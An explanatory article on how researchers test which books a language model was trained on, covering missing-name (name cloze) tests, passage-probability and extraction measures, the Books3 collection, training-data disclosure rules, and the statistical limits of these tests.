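# Testing which books a language model has read: missing-name tests and passage probabilities

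## Why test a model to learn which books it was trained on?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers make one by feeding it an enormous collection of writing, the training data, and adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, until it is good at predicting that text. Many of these collections include books, which supply long stretches of connected prose. Developers seldom publish the titles, so since 2023 researchers have tried to work them out from the behaviour of the finished model, using two kinds of test. In the first, researchers remove a character's name from a passage and have the model fill it in. In the second, they compute how likely the model is to reproduce a passage of a book word for word.

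Some literary scholars use language models to measure things in novels, and a model's accuracy on a novel from its training data is a poor guide to its accuracy on one it has never processed. *Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023) found that OpenAI's models gave better estimates of a novel's year of publication, and of how much time passes in a scene, for books they had memorized. A scholar who does not know the training data cannot build a test set that leaves those books out. *Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) approaches the question from economics. Owners of text now license it to AI companies (Reddit's deals reportedly bring in $60 million a year), but there is no agreed way to work out what a given body of text adds to a model. Authors who have sued AI companies need an answer about particular titles. Average figures are of little use to them because courts generally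 judge infringement one work at a time, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) points out.

### How training changes the probability of a text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The cat sat on the", it might give "mat" 30%, "floor" 10% and "parliament" close to 0%. To generate text, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

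During training, a program takes a piece of real text, checks how much probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that probability. Over trillions of tokens, most of these small adjustments combine into general patterns of grammar, fact and style. Some leave a trace of one specific text, particularly if the text appears many times in the data.

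Training on a book leaves its clearest trace in long passages. A passage's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all the tokens before it, and this product shrinks quickly. Cooper and colleagues calculate that even at 90% per token, a 50-token passage has a probability of only about 0.5%. Ordinary unfamiliar prose has a far lower probability because most sentences could continue in many ways, so a long, distinctive passage with a probability near 1% needs an explanation.

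### Four claims about one novel

When people say that a model "has read" a book, they may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next. J. K. Rowling's *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* shows how much these meanings can differ.

The weakest claim is that the model can correctly answer questions about the book. A model can name Harry Potter's school and his two best friends even if its training data doesn't contain a single sentence of the novel, because encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan sites often repeat those facts.

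A second claim is that the training data contained quotations from the book. This is almost certain for this novel if the model was trained on web pages. When Chang and colleagues searched Google for ten short word strings from the novel, they got an average of 3,074 results per string. A model can learn such quotations without being trained on the whole book. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The model gave high probability to text in only four small areas of the book, all famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

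Most people want to know whether the developer trained the model on a book's full text. This depends on which files went into the training run, and it can be true even if nothing in the finished model shows it. Meta's Llama models and Pythia, a family of research models from the group EleutherAI, were trained on the full text of the Harry Potter novel, because their developers used Books3, a collection of pirated books that contains it.

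The last claim, that the model retained the text, is about its current parameters. In a 2025 paper, Cooper and colleagues measured how much of the novel lies in 50-token passages that a model will reproduce exactly, with a probability of at least 1%, when given the preceding 50 tokens. The share was 90.89% for Llama 3.1 70B, 25.48% for the older Llama 1 65B, and 0.40% for Pythia 12B. All three models were trained on the full text, so a low score cannot be taken as a sign that the book was absent from the training data. The figures do not show why the scores differ, because the models differ in size and in much else about their training.

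It is safer to infer what a model was trained on from what it remembers than the reverse. If a model retains long, distinctive passages of a novel, those passages were in its training data in some form. But they may have come from one file or been scattered over thousands of web pages, and it is harder to tell which for a famous book than for an obscure one.

### Membership inference, memorization and extraction

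Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Chang and colleagues describe their missing-name test as a membership inference query. In practice, the "given text" has to include close variants, because a model learns much the same thing from a second edition or a scan with a few errors as from the original. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) handles this by fixing in advance how far two sequences may differ and still count as the same.

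Memorization means that a model has retained specific text from its training data, and a sign of it is that the model assigns that text an unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to output text it has memorized. Repeating a paragraph that the user supplies doesn't count, because a chatbot told to do this will repeat the paragraph whether or not it was in the training data.

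Extraction is narrower than memorization because it requires the model to output the text. Cooper and colleagues calculate that for Llama 3.1 70B, a 50-token passage from a book can count as memorized at a probability as low as 10<sup>-27</sup>, because comparable text from outside the training data has an even lower probability. At a billion attempts a second, the expected wait for the model to output such a passage would be about 30 billion years. Anyone who can read the model's probabilities can still detect that the passage affected its parameters.

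A researcher who tries and fails to extract a novel from a model cannot conclude that the developer left it out of the training data. Models do not memorize everything they are trained on, and some of what they do memorize cannot be extracted reliably with any prompt. The failure is evidence only about that model and that method of prompting.

### Books3

Much of the research on books in training data relies on Books3, because it is one of the few large book collections whose contents outsiders can check. Shawn Presser, an independent developer, compiled it from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site for e-books. According to Jia and Nagaraj, he wanted to recreate the kind of book data that OpenAI had presumably used for GPT-3. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for the_pile_books3* describes Books3 as "all of bibliotik" in plain text. In *Datasheet for the Pile*, Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022)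 count 196,640 documents and about 101 GiB of text. They add that Presser has not made every step of the collecting and processing public.

The collection leans heavily toward recent commercial publishing. Jia and Nagaraj cite figures of more than 30,000 titles from Penguin Random House and its imprints, 14,000 from HarperCollins and 7,000 from Macmillan. Almost 80% of the books date from 2000 to 2019, and almost 14% from 2013 and 2014 alone.

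EleutherAI put all of Books3 into the Pile, an 825 GiB collection of 22 text sources that it released so that people outside the big companies could train large models. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Pile* that they wanted books for research on how models handle long contexts. They weighted Books3 so that one pass over the Pile goes through it one and a half times, which makes it 12.07% of the mixture. Any model trained on the complete Pile was therefore trained on Books3, including GPT-Neo and GPT-J, two early open models.

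Jia and Nagaraj write that Presser compiled Books3 in October 2022, which cannot be right. Gao and colleagues cited it as a 2020 work in their January 2021 paper, and by January 2022 Biderman and colleagues had listed several models trained on the Pile. Jia and Nagaraj probably meant 2020. The date matters when checking a test, because a book first published in 2021 cannot be in the collection, although the 2022 date would allow it.

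Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, has since withdrawn its copy of Books3 over reported copyright infringement, but lists of the titles survive. For Llama and Pythia, researchers can use these lists to check whether a test works, because the listed books were certainly in the training data. The lists are less useful for identifying books a model wasn't trained on, because a book missing from Books3 may have reached the model by another route. The programmer Simon Willison notes that Anthropic started its own library with pirated e-books from Books3 and two other sources, PiLiMi and LibGen, though this doesn't show that any given model was trained on them.

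### What developers disclose in 2026

The law now requires more disclosure than it did when this research began. Since 2 August 2025, developers who place a general-purpose model on the European Union's market have had to publish a summary of its training content. For models already on sale by then, they have until August 2027. Regulators gained the power to check compliance on 2 August 2026, but WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* notes that the Commission will not audit individual content.

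The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for disclosure, which requires developers to reveal little about books. They must name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of the public data they used in that medium, according to Spain's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2025). Books3 contains about 32 billion tokens, estimated from the average tokens per byte that Gao and colleagues give for the Pile. It would exceed 3% only if a developer's public text datasets totalled roughly a trillion tokens or less, and leading developers now train on more than ten trillion tokens of text overall.

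The summaries from the largest companies confirm this. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a vast archive of web pages. It lists web content, reference materials, technical documentation and source code among the text used, and never mentions books. OpenAI reports using a US government list of piracy markets as a signal when excluding websites. This is relevant to pirate libraries, but it doesn't show whether any particular book was in the training data. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, names no datasets. Where the template asks for a list, Google refers to data from "educational, government, legal, and research sectors".

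The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin grades these documents. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had mentioned any of the data sources now at issue in lawsuits over AI training. The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, with 46 models for which the lab could find none. The lab gives OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The top grades go to smaller developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative.

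California also has a disclosure law, in force since 1 January 2026 and catalogued in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*. OpenAI responded with a few general paragraphs, titled *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, in which it acknowledges using "data that may be protected by copyright" but again does not mention books. In December 2025, an OpenAI representative told state lawmakers that they should not make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in a training set, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025).

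A few developers publish all their training data. Anyone can search the training corpus of OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, to check whether it includes a particular book. But the search would not show how much of the book the model retained.

### What access each test needs

The missing-name test needs only the model's answers, so a researcher can run it on any commercial chatbot through the interface customers use. Chang and colleagues chose it partly because OpenAI did not share word probabilities at the time.

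Measuring the probability of a passage requires more access to the model than a missing-name test does. The researcher runs the model once over the real text and records the probability it gave to each next token. Commercial interfaces seldom expose those numbers for text the user supplies, so in practice the method works on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Cooper and colleagues restrict it further to base models, which continue a text, because a chatbot tends to reply to a passage instead. The more precise measurement is therefore available for Llama and Pythia, while Chang and colleagues had only GPT-4's answers to work with.

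## How does the missing-name test work, and which books did it find in GPT-4?

Chang and colleagues had only GPT-4's answers to work with, so they needed a question that a model could hardly answer correctly without knowledge of the book. They chose to ask for names, which are harder to predict from the surrounding words than many other words in a novel. After "she opened the", "door" is a good guess in almost any book, but grammar doesn't determine whether the woman at the door is Kate or Gerty. A correct name therefore has to come from knowledge of the book or from a good guess.

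Chang and colleagues presented the method in December 2023 at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. They called the task a name cloze, because "cloze" is the usual term for a fill-in-the-blank exercise. They chose passages with no other names, since a second name could reveal the answer. Jia and Nagaraj later applied the method to 12,916 books.

### How the researchers made the passages

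To find suitable passages in hundreds of novels, the researchers used *BookNLP*, a free program for analysing long English texts that David Bamman, one of the four, had released in 2021. It marks every reference to a person, building, town or country, natural location, vehicle or organization, and records whether the reference is a proper name, an ordinary noun or a pronoun. The researchers used it to collect the passages of 40 to 60 tokens (words and punctuation marks) that contained one person's name and no other named entity. Each passage consisted of whole sentences, typically a few. The researchers drew 100 passages at random from each book and dropped any book that had fewer.

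In a passage from E. L. James's *Fifty Shades of Grey*, the narrator is about to interview a man she knows nothing about. She takes a list of questions from her backpack, "inwardly cursing ____ for not providing me with a brief biography". GPT-4 correctly filled in the missing name, Kate. A reader who doesn't know the novel could work out that the blank probably stands for a friend or colleague, but not the name. Other passages contain more clues. In one from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*, a man and his family carry baskets of seed-yams to their farm, and the yams alone narrow down the setting. GPT-4 correctly answered "Okonkwo".

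BookNLP overlooks some names, so some passages will contain a second name that should have ruled them out. Its documentation lists an F1 score of 88.2 for the smaller version and 90.0 for the larger, where 100 would mean that it finds every entity and marks nothing by mistake. Its accuracy on the test novels is probably close to these figures, because its developers trained it on classics and about 500 contemporary books of the same kinds.

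Chang and colleagues used two baselines to show how hard the task is. Someone who answered "Mary", the most frequent name in the collection, for every passage would be right 0.6% of the time. One person who tried 100 random passages got none right.

### The prompt

The researchers began the prompt by telling the model that it had seen the passage in its training data. They then asked for the proper name that fills the blank, said it was exactly one word long, and told the model to guess even if it was uncertain. Finally, they gave two solved examples, with the answers "Ponyboy" and "Gerty", followed by the passage to complete.

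The opening claim was the same for all 57,100 passages, true or not, so it cannot explain why one book scored higher than another. The test scores only the name the model gives, not any apparent agreement that it has read the book. Requiring a guess keeps a model that would otherwise decline to answer from scoring zero on a book it has partly memorized, but some correct answers will then be lucky guesses.

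Zhang, Seminck and Amsili (2024), in *Remember to Forget*, ran the same passages, with almost the same prompt, through several open-weight models. Three Mistral models averaged just under 1%. Llama 2 7B, OLMo 7B and two sizes of Pythia scored lower, between 0.01% and 0.27%, although Pythia's developers had trained it on Books3. The models could have failed because they misunderstood the instructions, so the researchers gave Mistral 7B extra training on solved examples of the task, taken from public-domain books. Its average rose only from 0.83% to 0.89%, so misunderstanding the task probably does not explain that model's low score.

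### What the test found in 571 novels

Chang and colleagues tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which at the time ran on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Putting every passage through both models cost about $400. The 571 books were all English-language fiction, published between 1749 and 2020:

- 91 classics from before 1923, from a research collection named LitBank
- 90 nominees for the Pulitzer Prize
- 95 bestsellers from the lists of the *New York Times* and *Publishers Weekly*
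- 101 novels by Black authors, from the Black Book Interactive Project and the award winners of the Black Caucus of the American Library Association
- 95 works from outside the United States and Britain
- 99 genre novels: science fiction and fantasy, horror, mystery and crime, romance, and action and spy stories

The classics came from Project Gutenberg, a website of free public-domain e-books. The researchers bought printed copies of the rest, scanned them and converted the images to text with software. This process usually leaves a few errors, which would cause problems in a test of exact wording but matter little when the model only has to supply a name.

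A book's score is the share of its 100 passages for which the model gives the right name. GPT-4's highest score was 98%, for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*.

| Book | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lewis Carroll, *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* (1865) | 98% | 82% |
| J. K. Rowling, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* (1997) | 76% | 43% |
| Nathaniel Hawthorne, *The Scarlet Letter* (1850) | 74% | 29% |
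| Jane Austen, *Emma* (1815) | 70% | 10% |
| George Orwell, *1984* (1949) | 57% | 30% |
| J. R. R. Tolkien, *The Fellowship of the Ring* (1954) | 51% | 20% |
| E. L. James, *Fifty Shades of Grey* (2012) | 49% | 16% |
| Suzanne Collins, *The Hunger Games* (2008) | 48% | 14% |
| Chinua Achebe, *Things Fall Apart* (1958) | 30% | 16% |
| Frank Herbert, *Dune* (1965) | 26% | 8% |
| Harper Lee, *To Kill a Mockingbird* (1960) | 25% | 14% |
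| Toni Morrison, *Beloved* (1987) | 8% | 4% |
| Stephen King, *The Shining* (1977) | 7% | 4% |

Public-domain classics dominate the top of the full ranking. Among the 20 highest-scoring books still in copyright, 12 are science fiction or fantasy. The scores then fall quickly, to only 7% for the fiftieth copyrighted book. From the same data, Zhang and colleagues calculate an average score of 6.81% for GPT-4 and 2.51% for ChatGPT. They also report that most books scored at or near zero with every model, and say that probably only the few exceptions should count as memorized.

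GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored fairly close to each other on *Alice*, but GPT-4 scored seven times as high on *Emma*. Anyone can download *Emma* from Project Gutenberg, so ChatGPT was probably trained on it too but retained less of it than GPT-4 did. Neither model's scores apply to the several generations of models OpenAI has released since.

The averages by category differ even more sharply than one might expect from the list of titles:

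| Category | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---:|---:|
| Classics from before 1923 | 24.4% | 7.2% |
| Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% | 10.8% |
| Horror | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| Bestsellers | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Action and spy novels | 3.2% | 0.7% |
| Mystery and crime | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Romance | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Pulitzer Prize nominees | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Fiction from outside the US and Britain | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Novels by Black authors | 1.7% | 1.1% |

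A few famous titles account for much of this. The 99 genre novels cover five genres, or about 20 books each, so *Harry Potter* alone contributes nearly 4 of the 23.5 percentage points for science fiction and fantasy. Strong sales evidently didn't ensure a high score, since the bestsellers averaged only 3.3%. Many bestsellers of past decades have few readers today, and GPT-4 tended to score higher on books whose passages appear more often on the web.

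Chang and colleagues were particularly concerned about the books with the lowest scores. Scholars who use GPT-4 to study fiction are using a model that remembers *Alice* and Sherlock Holmes in detail, but very little of most novels by Black authors or by writers from outside the United States and Britain. In the two collections of novels by Black authors, GPT-4 averages 1.91% on the Black Book Interactive Project and 1.12% on the award winners. There are exceptions, such as Zora Neale Hurston's *Their Eyes Were Watching God* at 25%. The low averages, like any low score, do not show that OpenAI left these books out of the training data.

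### How the test found *Fifty Shades of Grey* in BERT

The researchers also ran the test on BERT, an older Google model built to fill in missing words. They gave it the passages without instructions to learn how often a model would produce the right name just by predicting a plausible word. BERT could answer with any word, and it scored close to zero on almost every book, but it got 13% of the names right on *Fifty Shades of Grey*.

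Google trained BERT on Wikipedia and on BookCorpus, a collection whose creators described it as "free books written by yet unpublished authors". But when Chang and colleagues searched a copy of BookCorpus on Hugging Face, they found *Fifty Shades of Grey*, one of the best-selling novels of its decade, along with other commercially published novels such as Diana Gabaldon's *Outlander* and Dan Brown's *The Lost Symbol*. E. L. James first posted her story on a fan fiction site around 2009, three years before Vintage Books published it, which may be how it ended up among the free books.

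The most convincing result in the paper is about BERT, a model that few people would now use to study novels. An odd score led the researchers to suspect that a particular book was in BERT's training data, and they were able to look in the collection and find it. Nobody outside OpenAI can check GPT-4's training data this way.

The scores for the other two books are less clear-cut. BERT got 7% on *Outlander* and 5% on *The Lost Symbol*, and a researcher without access to BookCorpus might well have dismissed both figures. It also got 4% on *Inferno*, which has the same author, Dan Brown, and the same hero, Robert Langdon, as *The Lost Symbol*, so a model trained on one book could supply some of the names missing from the other. BERT got 3% on each of the two James Bond novels among the 50 highest-scoring copyrighted books, and Bond's name is familiar even to people who haven't read Ian Fleming.

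### Do the scores measure how well a model knows a book?

Chang and colleagues could not inspect GPT-4's training data, so they looked for other signs that a high score reflects familiarity with a book. They started with the wrong answers, because a model that is much more familiar with some novels than others should give names from the familiar ones even when those names are wrong.

To test this, they took the tenth of the books with the highest GPT-4 scores and the tenth with the lowest. For each group they listed the names most closely associated with its books, and they made the two lists equally long, with no name on both. They then went to other books, which they had kept aside for this purpose, and counted how often the models' wrong answers came from each list:

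$$o = \log\frac{\Pr(\text{answer is a name from high-scoring books} \mid \text{error})}{\Pr(\text{answer is a name from low-scoring books} \mid \text{error})}$$

A value of zero would mean that names from the two lists appeared equally often among the errors. The result was 1.34 for ChatGPT and 1.37 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, names from the high-scoring books appeared nearly four times as often as names from the low-scoring ones. The researchers also repeatedly shuffled the names between the lists at random and almost never got a value that large (p < 0.0001).

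Chang and colleagues conclude that information from memorized books "bleeds out" into a model's handling of other stories. Part of the effect may instead reflect how common the names are. Many of the high-scoring books are nineteenth-century British and American classics, and if their characters tend to have common names, a model would often produce those names anyway. Shuffling the lists shows that the difference is not due to chance, but it does not correct for how common each name is in English.

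The researchers then gave the models a random 250-word passage from each book and asked what year it was written. Historians and literary scholars often need to date texts, normally from clues in the language or details such as a mention of aeroplanes. GPT-4 was off by an average of 0.6 years for the tenth of books with the highest name scores, and by 14.5 years for the tenth with the lowest. For ChatGPT, the errors were 3.3 and 29.8 years. ChatGPT also declined to date 9% of the low-scoring books, but only 4% of the high-scoring ones.

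These differences are too large to be chance, and the pattern holds across the whole collection. The rank correlation between a book's name score and its date error was −0.37 for GPT-4 and −0.39 for ChatGPT, where −1 would mean that the error always fell as the score rose. So the name scores predict how a model performs on a task that involves no missing names. But a model can date a passage without remembering the text around it. As Chang and colleagues point out, it may recognize *Pride and Prejudice* and then recall the publication date, which it could have learned from an encyclopedia. The check is good evidence that the model can identify high-scoring books, but weaker evidence that it was trained on their full text.

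To get around this problem, the researchers asked GPT-4 how much time passes within each 250-word passage, since no encyclopedia gives the answer for a randomly chosen page. They compared GPT-4's answers with their own estimates, which they made without knowing which group a passage came from. The rank correlation was 0.50 for the highest-scoring tenth of the books and 0.27 for the lowest, but the margins of error were wide (0.25 to 0.72, and −0.02 to 0.59) and the difference was not statistically significant. When they compared the highest and lowest fifths instead, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.47 and 0.46. It is therefore unclear whether GPT-4 judges the passage of time better in books it has memorized. If it does, the effect is probably limited to the few books it knows best.

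### How much a score can owe to luck

A score based on 100 passages is an estimate, like an opinion poll with 100 respondents. Chang and colleagues do not give margins of error for single books, but readers can calculate them with the binomial distribution, the standard formula for counting successes in repeated independent tries.

If a model gets 3 of a book's 100 passages right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. Its true accuracy might be no better than that of someone who always answers "Mary", or slightly higher than GPT-4's accuracy on *Beloved*. The human baseline is also uncertain, since someone who gets 0 out of 100 could have a true success rate of up to 3.6%. For the first *Harry Potter* novel, the interval is roughly 66% to 84%, which is far above any plausible rate of lucky guesses but too wide to show whether GPT-4 does better on this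 book than on *The Scarlet Letter*.

The more books a researcher tests, the more likely it is that some will score well by luck. If a model knew none of the 571 novels and guessed each name correctly 0.6% of the time, any given book would have a 2.3% chance of scoring 3% or more. About 13 of the 571 would do so, and a researcher who picked them out as books the model knew would be wrong about every one. About two books would score 4% or more, and the chance that any book reached 5% would be only one in five.

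This kind of luck affects averages over a whole category much less. The 101 novels by Black authors supplied 10,100 passages, and GPT-4 got about 170 of them right. That is clearly better than always answering "Mary", which would be right about 0.6% of the time, or for about 61 passages. GPT-4 may have remembered parts of some of these books, or it may just be better at guessing names.

The calculation also depends heavily on the 0.6%, which is an average over all the books. Always answering "Mary" would score much higher on a novel whose heroine has that name, and zero on a novel without a Mary. A language model can guess better than that by using clues in the passage about a character's sex, period and country. If it recognizes the book, it can name the main character, who was the right answer for 29.48% of the passages according to Zhang and colleagues. If the true rate of lucky guesses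 were 2% instead of 0.6%, about 185 of the 571 books would score 3 or more without any memorization.

Newer models can be very good at guessing missing names in text they haven't read. In *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the test on about 100 extracts from scientific papers that appeared after the models' training data ended, and about 100 from papers of late 2020, which they assumed the models had been trained on. Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the right name for 60% of the new extracts and 64% of the old ones. GPT-4o did so for 50% and 61%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo for 30% and 40%. No model's answers separated the two groups of papers much better than chance.

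These rates cannot be compared with the 0.6% for novels, because the extracts were longer and could contain several names, and a name in a scientific paper may well be that of a famous method or dataset. Janicki and colleagues found that most of the models guessed a missing name more easily when the extract contained many others, which supports Chang and colleagues' decision to allow only one. The figures still show that the rate of lucky guesses depends on the type of text and the model, so researchers have to measure it for each new combination.

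The direct way to measure it for fiction is to run the test on control text, here novels published after the model's training data ended. Chang and colleagues had none, because the newest books in their collection date from 2020 and the training data for GPT-3.5 Turbo ran until September 2021.

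## Can a model supply the name without remembering the passage?

In *OWL*, Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) ran the missing-name test on passages from nine books published in 2024, including Emily Henry's *Funny Story* and a Stephen King collection. The models they tested supplied the right name 1.5% of the time on average. On 20 older, mostly famous books, GPT-4o got 38.6% right, so blind guessing explains very little of its score.

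Models released in 2026 can still guess a missing name without having read the passage. For *ANIMASK*, a study of role play, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) needed stories that had not been read by six such models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They collected 20 English stories from 2026 magazines and 20 unpublished Chinese drama scripts, and ran a name cloze on 50-word passages as one of five checks for memorization. The checks raised some flags, but a manual review found no memorization, and some of the flags came from names that are easy to guess. The researchers replaced one story because any model could guess its hidden names. They do not report accuracy rates, so their work does not show how common such guesses are.

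Tests on new fiction miss one kind of guess, though. With a famous novel, a model can recognize the book and pick a name from its cast without remembering the passage. It cannot do this with a novel it has never come across, so it has to guess from the passage alone.

### From the book to the main character

Zhang and colleagues noticed this shortcut when they reran the 2023 test on open-weight models. A passage from *Harry Potter* may still mention Muggles, the series' word for people without magic, after the researchers have removed the only name. Some passages also contain names that BookNLP missed, such as Hogwarts and Voldemort. A character's speech can also reveal the book, as the gamekeeper Hagrid's heavy dialect does. A model that recognizes the book can then answer with the main character's name, and would be right nearly 30% of the time.

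In one of their examples, Hagrid says "Look what she had fer a sister!" and someone asks, "So what is ____?" The missing word is "Quidditch", the wizards' sport, which BookNLP evidently mistook for a person. "Harry" would be wrong, but a model that had learned about the series only from fan sites might still find the right word.

The wrong answers on J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Silmarillion* suggest that ChatGPT used the shortcut. Melkor, the book's chief villain, is the right answer to eight of its 100 passages, but ChatGPT never gave that name. It answered "Aragorn" four times, although Aragorn, a hero of *The Lord of the Rings*, was never the right answer. ChatGPT apparently recognized Tolkien's world and guessed one of its best-known characters. Twelve passages from one book are too few to show how often this happens elsewhere.

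Srivastava and colleagues recorded a case in which Llama 3.1 405B wrote out its reasoning. The model first gave "Fahrenheit", then wrote that this was part of a title and that a character from a novel such as *Fahrenheit 451* would be more plausible. Its final answer was Mildred, a character in that novel, but the correct answer was Hermione.

Their data also show how often a model can take the first step. With the character's name hidden, Llama 3.1 70B correctly gave the book's title and author for 43.8% of the English passages, but it supplied the missing name for only about 23%. Because it recognized the book far more often than it found the name, many of its correct names could have come from the shortcut. The figures do not show how many did.

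Any score should be judged against how often the main character is the answer in that book. GPT-4 did very well on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and *Emma*, which both have the heroine's name in the title. Srivastava and colleagues point out that names like Alice are overrepresented in the 2023 passages. They sampled their own passages so that no character dominated, which makes GPT-4o's 38.6% harder to explain by a habit of naming the main character. However, their passages could be longer than the original 40 to 60 tokens and could contain the hidden name more than once. Across all models, accuracy rose from about 9% on the shortest passages to 33% on the longest.

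A better control would be a new book about familiar characters. Cooper and colleagues used one in a different test, pairing Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* with *The Secret of Secrets*, his 2025 novel from the same series. On a missing-name test, a model that had never been trained on the new novel could still answer "Langdon", and its score would show how often a model can get the name right just from knowing the series.

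### The test on open models and in French

The shortcut may explain part of the high scores for science fiction and fantasy, the genres with the most invented words. Mistral 7B got 3.45% of the names right in that category and 2.21% in the classics from before 1923, but no more than 0.7% in any other category. GPT-4 also scored highest in those two categories. The classics are free to copy and contain few words like "Quidditch", so memorization is a more plausible explanation for their scores.

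Scores also rose with a book's popularity on the web. The rank correlation between a book's score and its number of Google results was 0.54 for GPT-4 and 0.31 for Mixtral 8x7B, a larger Mistral model. It was close to zero for Pythia, which got so few names right that its scores hardly varied between books. These correlations cannot distinguish memory from recognition, because a popular book has both more copied passages and more discussion online.

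The open models' low average scores suggest that they seldom used the shortcut, since a model that often recognized the books and named their main characters would have scored far higher. Extra training on the task barely changed Mistral 7B's average.

Larger models may be better at both remembering and recognizing. On the famous books in OWL, accuracy rose from 8.5% for Llama 3.1 8B to 33.1% for the 405B version. Zhang and colleagues saw no benefit from size, but the models they compared all scored close to zero.

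Zhang and colleagues then built a French test from 575 books in the Chapitres corpus, a collection of about 3,000 digitized French books. They used a French version of BookNLP and again drew 100 passages per book. Averaged over the six genres and weighted by the number of books in each, the scores were:

| Model | Right name as first answer |
|---|---:|
| CamemBERT Large, a French model similar to BERT | 0.7% |
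| Mistral 7B | 0.6% |
| FlauBERT Large, also similar to BERT | 0.1% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.1% |

CamemBERT's lead depends on a more generous scoring rule, though the researchers describe it as by far the best model. They also counted its answer as correct if the right name was among its five most likely words, which raised its average to about 2.9%. It and Mistral were nearly level when only first answers counted. Always answering "Mary" scores 0.6% in English, so these averages are no evidence that the models had memorized French novels in general. CamemBERT and Mistral did best on children's books, at a little under 1%, and all the models did better on public-domain books than on copyrighted ones.

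### What a translated passage can show

A model may also know the story well enough to work out who is in a scene without remembering the author's wording. Translating the passage helps separate these two kinds of knowledge, because it keeps the events but replaces nearly all the words.

Srivastava and colleagues chose 20 English novels, half of them in the public domain, and matched 3,154 passages with official translations into Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese. They then used Microsoft Translator to translate the passages into Sesotho, Yoruba, Setswana, Tahitian, Maithili and Malagasy. They had searched Google, Amazon, Goodreads and Open Library for existing translations into these six languages and found none. With the originals, this makes 31,540 passages in ten languages.

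The models had three tasks: to name the book and its author, to supply a missing character name, and to continue a passage from its first half. GPT-4o's results on the first two were:

| Version of the passage | Title and author | Missing name |
|---|---:|---:|
| English original | 92.3% | 38.6% |
| Official translation | 83.4% | 19.7% |
| New machine translation | 69.4% | 6.3% |

The official translations are weak evidence that knowledge passes from one language to another, because all of them are in LibGen, the pirate library, and a model may have been trained on the Spanish or Turkish text itself. The new translations rule this out, and GPT-4o still supplied about 600 correct names in 9,564 attempts. It cannot have found them by recalling the Sesotho or Tahitian text.

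The correct names could have come from knowledge of the scene, from the main-character shortcut or from luck. GPT-4o's 6.3% is well above the 1.5% for new books, but the 1.5% is an average over several models reading English, and GPT-4o may guess better than most of them. Llama 3.1 70B got 1.8% on the new translations and the 8B version got 0.9%, and neither is clearly above the control. Only GPT-4o's result is a clear sign that a model can produce the right name from content alone.

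Wording probably accounts for some, but perhaps not all, of the drop from 38.6% to 6.3%. Models read Tahitian less well than English, and the machine translations contain errors. The book is also harder to recognize without the character's name. When the researchers hid it, the share of new translations identified by title and author fell from 36.5% to 6.7% across all models.

They also shuffled the words within each passage. This lowered the models' average score on the English name test by 11.7 percentage points but left it well above zero. A model cannot simply continue a remembered sentence when the words are out of order, so some of its correct answers must depend on which words the passage contains, regardless of order.

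In the continuation task, the models showed much less knowledge of the exact text. The researchers scored each continuation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with the original in short strings of letters and words. Llama 3.1 70B scored 25.4 on the English originals, while the average for the 2024 books was 18.7. The same model named the title and author of 76.2% of the older passages, so it evidently knew these books well enough to recognize them, but its continuations are little evidence that it could recite them.

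A correct name is therefore evidence that a model knows something about a book, whether its plot, its characters or its text. Showing that the model retained the author's sentences requires testing more than the name.

### Asking for the next ten tokens

A simple fix is to hide every name in the passage, so that none can identify the book. Janicki and colleagues tried this on their extracts from scientific papers. GPT-4o restored 39.5% of the names in the older papers and 31.6% in the new ones, and all six models did better on the older set. These gaps are modest given about 100 papers in each set, and the two sets may differ in other ways. In a novel, words like "Muggles" would also remain and could still identify the book.

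Zhang and colleagues tested ChatGPT on ordinary text instead of names. They put the missing name back into each passage, gave the model the first ten tokens and counted how many of its next ten tokens matched the book. Being able to name the hero adds almost nothing to the score on this test. Each passage also has ten tokens to score, so a book with 100 passages has 1,000 chances to show a partial match, which should help to distinguish between books with low scores.

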